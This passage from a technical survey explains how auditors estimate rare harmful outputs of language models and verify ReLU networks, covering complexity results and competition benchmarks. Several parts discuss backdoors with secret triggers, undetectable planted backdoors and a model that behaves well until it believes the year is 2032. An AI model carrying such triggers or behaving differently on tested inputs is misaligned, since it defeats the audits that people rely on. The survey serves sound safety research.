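The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 took only 500 samples. The reduction was similar for sycophancy and hallucination in reply to harmless but leading questions. It is useful, but far smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the idealised example. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

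The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples per request, and the comparison left out requests for which none of those samples was harmful, so estimates far below one in 10,000 are unconfirmed. For example, the estimated probability that Phi-4 replies harmfully to a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender is 5 × 10⁻¹², which could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

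Phi-4's estimate for one rewording of the same request was 1.5 × 10⁻³, high enough to check by plain sampling. Across 309 requests with 25 rewordings each, ordinary changes of wording often shifted the probability by orders of magnitude. When the researchers sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful replies did appear sooner. An auditor who has an accurate estimate for one prompt therefore knows little about what will happen when another user words the same request differently.

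### Forecasting the worst request

An auditor may want to know how bad the worst request will be once the model has millions of users. Let F(τ) be the share of requests for which the probability of a harmful reply is at most τ. If n future requests come independently from the same distribution, the chance that this probability exceeds τ for at least one of them is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If it exceeds τ for one request in 10,000, the chance of at least one such request is 63% among 10,000 requests and 99% among 50,000.

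F is hard to estimate near its upper end. An evaluation with 1,000 requests does not directly show how risky the riskiest request in a million is. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events, extrapolates from the shape of the distribution's upper tail. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues (2025) used it to forecast worst-case risk at deployment scale. Estimating each request's risk by sampling took too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a proxy.

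Angell and colleagues replaced the proxy with their own estimates. They randomly divided 7,725 reworded requests, used 30% to estimate F, and predicted the worst case among the other 70% well at several thresholds. This was a fairly easy test because a random division puts rewordings of the same request on both sides. Also, the set representing future requests was only a little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, while a real deployment might be thousands of times larger.

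Any such forecast assumes that extreme cases follow the trend in milder ones. That is plausible for requests that gradually wear down a model's reluctance. But a backdoor with a secret trigger has no milder cases, so the risks of ordinary requests don't reveal it.

### One-in-a-billion outputs in small transformers

To find out which estimates can be trusted at very low probabilities, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared estimates with the true values for transformers with one, two and four layers, small enough to run billions of times. The models always picked their most probable token, so all the randomness was in the prompts. The prompts came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or Spanish tokens, with each token drawn independently. The "behaviour" was producing a particular target token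 as the next token.

For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had a budget of 65,536 model calls, with which plain sampling would almost always see nothing. They tested four methods:

- *Independent token gradients* is a form of importance sampling. It uses gradients to find the input tokens that raise the target's score and makes them more common, while still drawing each token independently.
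- *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* takes a random walk through the prompts, replacing one token at a time and favouring prompts with a high target score. It can find combinations of tokens that only work together.
- *Quadratic logit decomposition* uses activations from just before the model's output. It splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then pairs every first part with every remainder. With n samples, this gives n² artificial ones.
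- *Gaussian logit difference*, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Both methods that search for inputs beat the quadratic method, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same constant. Token gradients did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in the larger models.

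Wu and Hilton's scoring influenced this ranking because it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high gets 1.4, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite loss. The input searches often returned zero, so before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. An auditor could not make this adjustment, because it requires the probabilities the auditor is trying to find.

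Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the raw estimates on the same benchmark, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also adapted *multilevel splitting*, an older technique for estimating rare events, to a language model's activations. The method starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, replaces them with slightly altered copies of the survivors, and repeats until the survivors produce the token. The estimate is the product of the survival rates, so six rounds with a 10% survival rate would give one in a million.

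When over- and underestimates counted about equally, multilevel splitting was the best method for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the quadratic method for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the quadratic method did better because its estimates tend to be too high. An auditor worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias. Neither method comes with a guarantee. The quadratic method treats the two parts of an activation as independent, which may be false. Multilevel splitting relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and errors in the tails of that distribution made some estimates for the hexadecimal prompts far too low.

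Even the reference values are uncertain for the smallest probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, and four appearances give a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 2.4 in a billion. An auditor of a large model would not have even these reference values to check estimates against. The behaviours that matter in a large model also span many tokens, and real prompts are not strings of independently drawn tokens.

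### Estimating without trusting samples

ARC, where Hilton works and Wu was visiting during the experiments, remains more interested in methods that use a model's internals, even though input search won Wu and Hilton's comparison. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. An input search would have to find an input with convincing fake evidence of that year, but a method that reads the weights might find the part of the model that changes its behaviour. In an extreme case, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a value that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. No feasible search will find an input with a given hash, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

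Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples an auditor needs. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe occurs only if three independent one-in-a-million events happen together. Sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs to see the catastrophe, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each event's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

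ARC conjectures that knowledge of this kind can always at least replace sampling, and calls this the *matching sampling principle*. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a piece of advice not much longer than the weights, such that for any tolerance ε:

1. The estimator takes no longer than about 1 ÷ ε² runs of the model.
2. Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the model's output, which is what the same number of random samples would achieve.
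3. It is *mechanistic*, which roughly means that it deduces the answer from the structure of the network.

The second condition applies on average over many random questions about the same network, because if there were one question, the advice could contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, a network might output 1 on each of 100 tested inputs out of 2ⁿ, when theory otherwise suggests an average of zero. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100 ÷ 2ⁿ until there was a reason to expect similar outputs on the other inputs. This caution matters if a model might behave well only on the inputs that testers are likely to try.

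An estimator that only matched sampling would not be accurate enough for rare behaviours. For a behaviour with rate p, the typical error of N samples is about √(p ÷ N). If p is one in a million and N is 10,000, that error is about ten times the rate. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure. The principle does not contradict the hardness results for exact and relative-error estimates, because it guarantees neither kind of estimate.

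### What ARC has achieved so far

In 2025 ARC found a mechanistic algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating how often all the outputs of a single random ReLU layer are positive at once. ARC's 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods for counting the solutions of random logical formulas and for computing the permanents of random matrices, which are related to determinants but hard to compute.

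The strongest result concerns networks with several layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the means and covariances of the activations, along with higher-order statistics called cumulants, which describe departures from a normal distribution. It never runs an input through the network. Tracking more orders takes more computation and, in wide enough networks, gives a more accurate estimate of the expected output.

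For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the algorithm provably needs less time than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256 and with the same amount of computation, the best versions' mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

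The gains extend to rare events. In one test, the event was an output neuron exceeding a high threshold, and the algorithm had about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below one in 5,695. The algorithm's error stayed under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it beat every other method in the test until the probabilities fell to nearly one in 57 million.

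All of this depends on the weights being random. When Wu and colleagues used the same estimates to train a small network to imitate another, training was slightly less efficient than with ordinary sampling, possibly because the guarantees weaken as training makes the weights less random. ARC has reported some progress on trained two-layer networks, but Hilton said in October 2025 that ARC had not demonstrated the principle for realistic transformers. Wu and colleagues list very deep networks, narrow networks and trained weights as open problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes training frontier models with such methods as a long way off.

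An ARC researcher described further obstacles in 2026. ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe structure in a network and feed it to an estimator. Nobody has a formula for the inputs that real users provide, and ARC has spent little time on this problem. Most cryptographers also believe that a program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing, to anyone with feasible computing power, beyond what its inputs and outputs already show. If someone disguised a model's weights in this way, reading them would give an auditor no advantage over sampling. ARC proposes to watch the training and record structure as it forms, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would not have that record.

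Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

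## Is there any input on which a neural network misbehaves?

To guarantee that a behaviour never occurs, an auditor needs a method that covers every input in a stated set at once. Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly for ReLU networks. Such a network turns a list x of d numbers into a fixed output g(x), and the question is whether any x in the set X pushes g(x) above a threshold τ. The set is often a box, which gives each number in the list a lowest and a highest allowed value. For a loan model, X might contain every applicant with an income between 20,000 and 30,000 euros, and an output above τ might mean a rejection. *Verification* answers the question by either proving that g(x) ≤ τ for every x in X or finding an x in X for which g(x) > τ.

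### A logic puzzle written as a network

The earlier conversion of a logical formula into a network assumed inputs of 0 or 1, but most networks also accept values in between, and the conversion can fail on those. Suppose a network adds up the truth values of the three literals in each clause (a literal is a variable or its negation) and caps each sum at 1. If every input is 0.5, each sum is 1.5, which is capped to 1, so every clause counts as true even if the formula has no solution.

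*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) closes the loophole with four ReLU units per clause. Let v be the value of a literal, which is x for the variable x and 1 − x for its negation.

1. Each of the three literals has a unit that outputs max(0, v − 1/2). Its weight in the final sum is 2/3.
2. The fourth unit takes the average of the three values and outputs max(0, average − 1/3). Its weight is −1.

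If t literals are true and the rest are false, the literal units add t/3 and the fourth unit subtracts (t − 1)/3, or nothing if t is 0. A true clause therefore contributes 1/3, however many of its literals are true, and a false clause contributes 0. Here are some outputs for the formula "(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)".

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | First clause | Second clause | Output |
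|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0) | 0.233 | 0.2 | 0.433 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/3 |

Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output of such a network. Its highest output is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy. With two clauses, the auditor can set τ = 1/2. Some input then produces an output above τ exactly when the formula has a solution, and (1, 0, 0) is such an input. The same construction works for any number of clauses, so a fast general verifier would also solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three literals per clause.

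The existence question is also in NP. The evidence for a "yes" is a list of which units are on. Once these are fixed, everything the network computes is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time. The existence question is therefore NP-complete, and verification is coNP-complete. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, credits the result to Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Sälzer and Lange (2021), who showed that the problem is hard even for very simple networks. It is already hard for networks with one hidden layer, like the one above.

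### Brute force over linear regions

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. Inputs that switch on the same units form a *linear region*, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A verifier can use a linear program to find the highest output in each region in turn.

In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit is on only on one side of a line. With 100 units, the lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of units being on or off. This gap shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows.

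| Inputs | Most regions with one hidden layer of 100 units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 5 | 79 million |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ |
| 100 or more | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Deeper networks have more regions, because each layer can divide the regions made by earlier layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of regions, and roughly the number of brute-force steps, as n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with n units per hidden layer, ℓ layers including the output layer, and d inputs. With 100 units per hidden layer, three hidden layers (ℓ = 4) and ten inputs, the formula gives 10⁶⁰.

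Brute force works on small cases. Soltanalian found the exact maximum of a network with three inputs and 32 units by having a program check the points where three of the relevant planes meet. The maximum over a box always lies at one of these points, and there were at most 8,436 of them.

### Does it help if the network has few inputs?

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, n^((ℓ−1)d) is a polynomial in n, but its degree grows with d. A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if some algorithm solves it in f(d) · Nᶜ steps, where N is the size of the instance, f is any function of d alone, and c does not depend on d. For d = 10 and N = 1,000, 2ᵈ · N is about a million steps, while Nᵈ is 10³⁰.

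Such an algorithm exists for some questions about ReLU networks, such as whether two different inputs ever give the same list of outputs. For a network with one hidden layer, the number of steps an earlier method needs is (d+1)ᵈ times a polynomial in n. With five input variables, the first factor is only 7,776.

Froese and colleagues show that the existence question is probably harder. Their result uses the W-hierarchy, a sequence of classes W[1], W[2] and so on, whose hardest problems are presumably not fixed-parameter tractable. The standard hard problem for W[1] is *clique*, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to each other. Trying every set of k vertices takes about nᵏ steps for a graph with n vertices, and nobody knows how to remove k from the exponent.

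A version of the clique problem can be converted into a network with one hidden layer and a number of inputs proportional to the clique size k. Some input gives a positive output exactly when the clique exists, so deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. For a network with ℓ layers the problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard, which is one level higher in the W hierarchy for each extra layer. If the depth is unrestricted, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

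Settling for an approximate answer doesn't make the problem much easier. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a network's maximum output to within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. As with rare behaviours, this is because such an estimate shows whether a maximum that is never negative is zero or positive. A moderate additive error can be just as hard to guarantee. Soltanalian's networks have a maximum of m/3 if all m clauses can be true together, and at most 0.3 · m if at most nine tenths of them can. Distinguishing these two cases is NP-hard. An estimate with an error below m/60, which is 100 for 6,000 clauses, would distinguish them, so guaranteeing that accuracy is NP-hard too.

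The network's *Lipschitz constant* limits how far the output can move when the input moves by a given distance. If it is small, no small change to an input can flip a clear decision, so computing it would be a useful substitute for full verification. But computing it is also NP-hard and W[ℓ−1]-hard, and with two or more hidden layers, so is approximating it. With one hidden layer, there is a randomised approximation algorithm that is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

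### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also claimed that brute force is essentially optimal. More precisely, for a fixed number of layers, no algorithm should achieve an exponent of n that grows more slowly than d. The claim assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. The connection runs through clique:

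1. Divide the m clauses of a formula into k groups.
2. For each group, draw one vertex for every way to satisfy all the clauses in it. Each clause has seven satisfying assignments, so a group has at most 7^(m/k) vertices.
3. Join two vertices from different groups if they agree on every variable they share. A clique with one vertex from each group is then a solution of the whole formula.

Trying every combination takes about 7ᵐ steps. An algorithm that found cliques with an exponent of √k instead of k would take only about 7^(m/√k) steps, and by letting k grow with m we could solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. A network verifier whose exponent grew more slowly than d would speed up clique-finding in the same way.

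The latest revision of their paper is dated 3 September 2026. On 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, it takes

2^(c · n · log log n ÷ √log n) steps, for some constant c,

times a polynomial in the number of variables and clauses. It works for every fixed limit on the length of the clauses, and it also counts the solutions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation, which also counts solutions. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a further simplification on 28 November.

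The improvement over 2ⁿ is tiny for any realistic n. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables. The algorithm as written starts to help only at even larger n. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the algorithm's published settings, it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

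The refutation does not give the auditor a faster verifier in theory either. To use the new algorithm, a verifier would have to write the network as a formula, and the obvious way to do this needs several variables for the binary digits of each number the network computes. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for some graph problems, whose natural formulas have about n · log n variables. The extra factor of log n is larger than the saving, so the algorithm gives no speedup on these problems.

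### Which lower bounds survive?

The NP-hardness of verification never depended on ETH. P versus NP is still open, and an algorithm that takes 2^(n ÷ 10) steps, or even 2^√n, is far from polynomial. Computational Complexity also points out that the algorithm gives no new result for some other NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Exact counting is still #P-hard, because that result doesn't depend on ETH either, although the new algorithms count solutions.

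The W-hierarchy results also still hold, but the refutation of ETH removes one reason to think they show intractability. ETH implied that W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable (FPT ≠ W[1]). Refuting ETH doesn't imply that FPT = W[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* explains that one version of ETH is equivalent to the claim that a smaller class, M[1], contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. That claim is now known to be false, but W[1] contains M[1] and may be strictly larger, and nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for clique.

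The proof that brute force is essentially optimal no longer holds, though the claim may still be true. FPT ≠ W[1] is too weak to replace ETH here, because it doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes n^√d steps. With 100 inputs and 100 units, that would mean 10²⁰ steps instead of 10²⁰⁰. A stronger assumption restores the bound for networks with one hidden layer. Molter reports that Szeider has proposed a *k × k Clique Hypothesis* about graphs whose vertices form a k × k grid. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can find a clique with one vertex from each row in 2^o(k log k) steps, where o(k log k) means that the exponent grows more slowly than k · log k. Trying all kᵏ combinations takes 2^(k log k) steps. If the hypothesis is true, the exponent for clique must grow in proportion to k, and the reduction by Froese and colleagues then implies that the exponent for verification must grow in proportion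 to d.

For networks with many inputs, an older assumption gives nearly as strong a lower bound as ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which states that no algorithm solves formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε > 0. The new algorithms are not fast enough to contradict this. Brunner and colleagues prove that the bound carries over to any problem that 3-SAT reduces to, provided the reduction's output is proportional in size to the formula. Soltanalian's reduction meets this condition, so under this hypothesis no verifier handles every network of size s in 2^(s^0.99) steps.

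| Claim about verification | Assumption before October 2026 | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method | P ≠ NP | unchanged |
| No fixed-parameter method in the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | unchanged |
| No method much faster than exponential in the network's size | ETH | slightly weaker bound, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
| No exponent that grows more slowly than the number of inputs | ETH | holds for one hidden layer if the k × k Clique Hypothesis is true |

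The bounds that no longer hold matter very little to an auditor, because they described how a perfect algorithm would behave on enormous instances, a limit that real verifiers were never going to reach. Whether real networks resemble the hard instances matters much more.

### Are the hard cases artificial?

The networks in these proofs encode puzzles through precisely chosen weights. Training does not set weights so precisely, and a slight change to the weights might eliminate the hard cases. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs can take exponentially long on specially constructed inputs but is fast in practice. *Smoothed analysis* explains the difference by taking the worst possible input, adding random noise to every number in it, and averaging the running time over the noise. For the simplex method, this average is polynomial.

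Soltanalian found in July 2026 that the same is not true of verification. The analysis starts with a network whose weights lie between −1 and 1, and adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. If a verifier were always right and had a polynomial average running time for every original network, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which few theorists believe. The result again holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

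The proof relies on the gap between m/3 and 0.3 · m described above. If the auditor sets τ halfway between the two, the highest output differs from the threshold by at least m/60, or about 0.0167 · m. Each clause adds a fixed number of weights, so the total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but Soltanalian bounds its average at only about 0.009 · m. The random shifts partly cancel out, and the chance that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below one in 2,900 for the 64 or more clauses that the proof uses. If a fast verifier existed, one could therefore solve the logic puzzle by building the network, adding the noise and running the verifier.

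The argument works only when the noise is small. With the same constants, it fails at a standard deviation of around 0.0009, when the bound on the noise reaches the margin. Noisier networks may still be hard, but this proof doesn't cover them. The theorem also doesn't establish whether typical trained networks are hard, because an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added. It does rule out the explanation that hard cases depend on exact coincidences among the weights.

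We therefore have no theorem showing whether trained networks are hard or easy to verify, and the evidence comes from running verifiers on them. But Wurm cites a proof by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in a network that no efficient method can tell from an honestly trained one.

### Backdoors, leaks and faulty weights

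An auditor may want to check for something more complicated than one bad output. Wurm's September 2026 paper classifies several security properties and finds that the classification depends on the activation function, how many times the question switches between "there is" and "for every", and whether the weights are known exactly.

If the activation function consists of straight pieces, as ReLU does, and the weights are fixed, a set of linear equations and inequalities can describe the whole network. This description is about as long as the network. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that there is an upper limit on the difficulty of any question expressed in these terms, which depends only on the question's pattern of "there is" and "for every". A question with a single "there is" is in NP, and one with a single "for every" is in coNP.

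| Question about a ReLU network | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is the output independent of a private part of the input? | coNP-complete |
| Does raising a given input never lower the output? | coNP-complete |
| Does the decision stay the same when only a protected attribute changes? | coNP-complete |
| Is there a backdoor trigger, built from a fixed set of values, that works on every input in the set? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
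| Is the network safe for every setting of the weights within given limits? | ∀ℝ-complete |

An auditor can answer the first three questions with existing, unmodified programs that check equivalence or ordinary output limits, once someone has rewritten each question in the right form.

The backdoor question has the form "is there a trigger such that, for every input, the network misbehaves?" Σ₂ᵖ is the class of questions with this pattern. It contains both NP and coNP, and most theorists believe it is larger than either. An auditor can test a particular trigger with one verification. But unless several complexity classes turn out to be equal, no fast procedure can search all the triggers with a polynomial number of such tests.

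Radiation, a bit-flip attack or analogue hardware can move the stored weights away from the values that the auditor tested. The weights then become unknowns that can multiply each other. Suppose a signal x passes through two weights in a row, so that the output is w₂ · w₁ · x. This is a constant times x when the weights are fixed, but when they can vary, requiring an output of 1 for an input of 1 imposes the equation w₁ · w₂ = 1. Networks can combine many such equations. Deciding whether some fault makes the network unsafe is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This problem defines the class ∃ℝ, which contains NP. The corresponding class for questions that begin with "for every" is ∀ℝ.

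Wurm proves that the problem remains this hard even if each weight can vary only within a very narrow interval, and even if the units have no activation function. Soltanalian's noise is different because it shifts the weights once, before verification starts, and the verifier then knows the new values. Existing verifiers cannot fully answer the question about faults because they rely on linear arithmetic.

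### Networks that are easy to verify

A network without activation functions is easy to verify if its weights are known, whatever its depth, because its layers combine into one *affine* function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. To find the highest output when each input has a fixed range, the auditor sets inputs with positive weights to their upper limits and inputs with negative weights to their lower limits. All the standard verification problems are in P for these networks, but the networks can represent only very simple behaviour.

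*Input-convex networks* are more expressive. All their weights after the first layer are zero or positive, so the output is a convex function of the input, meaning that its slope never decreases along any straight line. Froese and colleagues show that two versions of the Lipschitz constant are easier to compute for these networks. If the distance between two inputs is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, the constant can be computed in polynomial time. If the distance is the largest of those differences, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of input coordinates.

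Convexity explains both results. In any direction, a convex function is steepest far from the origin, where the network's biases no longer matter. The auditor can therefore set the biases to zero and run the network once per direction to measure the steepest slope in that direction. The first distance requires only the two directions along each axis, or 2d runs. The second requires a direction for every combination of plus and minus signs, or 2ᵈ runs. With 20 inputs, that is 40 runs for the first distance and about a million for the second.

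For an input-convex network, a linear program can find the lowest output over a box of inputs, which is enough to check whether the output ever falls below a threshold. Finding the highest output is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer, as an example from Soltanalian shows. Give every vertex of a graph an input between 0 and 1, and let the network add up the differences |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all the edges, using two ReLU units per edge. All the output weights are positive, so the network is input-convex. Its highest output is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when we split the vertices in two. Finding this number is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. If a developer uses an input-convex network to score loan applicants, an auditor can quickly check whether anyone in a given range scores below 0.2, but may have no feasible way to check whether anyone scores above 0.9.

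## What do neural network verifiers manage in practice?

No known verifier is fast on every ReLU network, but many practical networks are far easier to verify than the worst case. The leading verifiers all compute bounds on a network's output over a whole set of inputs at once. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into cases and compute bounds for each.

### Bounding a network with two hidden units

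Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

g = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

An auditor wants to prove that g never exceeds 2.5. Its highest value is actually 2, but the verifier has to work that out.

*Interval bound propagation* computes lower and upper bounds on the values in the network, one layer at a time. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 2, and g lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too loose. The first unit reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once, but the method bounds each unit separately.

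A *linear relaxation* keeps track of it by replacing each ReLU with a straight line. If a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two end points:

max(0, z) ≤ u · (z − l) ÷ (u − l)

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two units gives

g ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

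The x₂ terms cancel, which lowers the limit from 4 to 3. That still isn't enough to prove the property.

*Branch and bound* closes the gap. The verifier picks a unit and handles its on and off cases separately. In each case the unit is exactly linear, so it needs no relaxation.

| First unit | Second unit | Upper limit on g | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | not yet split | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 |
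| on | not yet split | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 | 3, so split again |
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

The three final cases cover every input and all have a limit of 2, which proves the property. If the auditor had asked about a threshold of 1.5 instead, the verifier could have returned the input (1, 0), where g is 2, as a counterexample.

A verifier that only computes bounds is *incomplete*. It never proves a false property, but it may return "unknown", as the linear relaxation would have done here. Branch and bound makes a verifier *complete*, meaning it always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time. But n undecided units can require 2ⁿ cases, so a complete verifier may still run out of time.

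The linear method above is called CROWN. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes two refinements. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so it can serve as a lower limit. α-CROWN adjusts this slope for each unit to get the tightest result. β-CROWN builds the "on" and "off" conditions into the same calculation, so a GPU can bound thousands of cases at once.

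### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The 2025 round had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams in 2026 chose one with a 24-gigabyte GPU. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

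The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which searches briefly for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, decided 46% of the questions.

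The overall share for the winner, α,β-CROWN, is slightly inflated because 1,080 of the questions concern tiny sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units each. It decided 91% of the remaining questions. Its results varied widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time per question | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
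| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | up to 35,000 | about 100 seconds | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 (images) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs (images) | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

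The SAT ReLU networks encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much like the networks in the hardness proofs. Four tools solved all 100 of them, so encoding such a formula does not necessarily make a network of this size hard to verify.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN answered every question about VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62% of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks, and these are harder to bound with straight lines. The questions also differed, since some of those about VGGNet-16 allowed only a single pixel to change, while the transformer benchmark excluded every question that a simple linear method could easily settle.

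Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the competition gives little reason to trust them. The designers had also removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that reported "proved" every time, whether or not it had a proof, would probably not be penalised.

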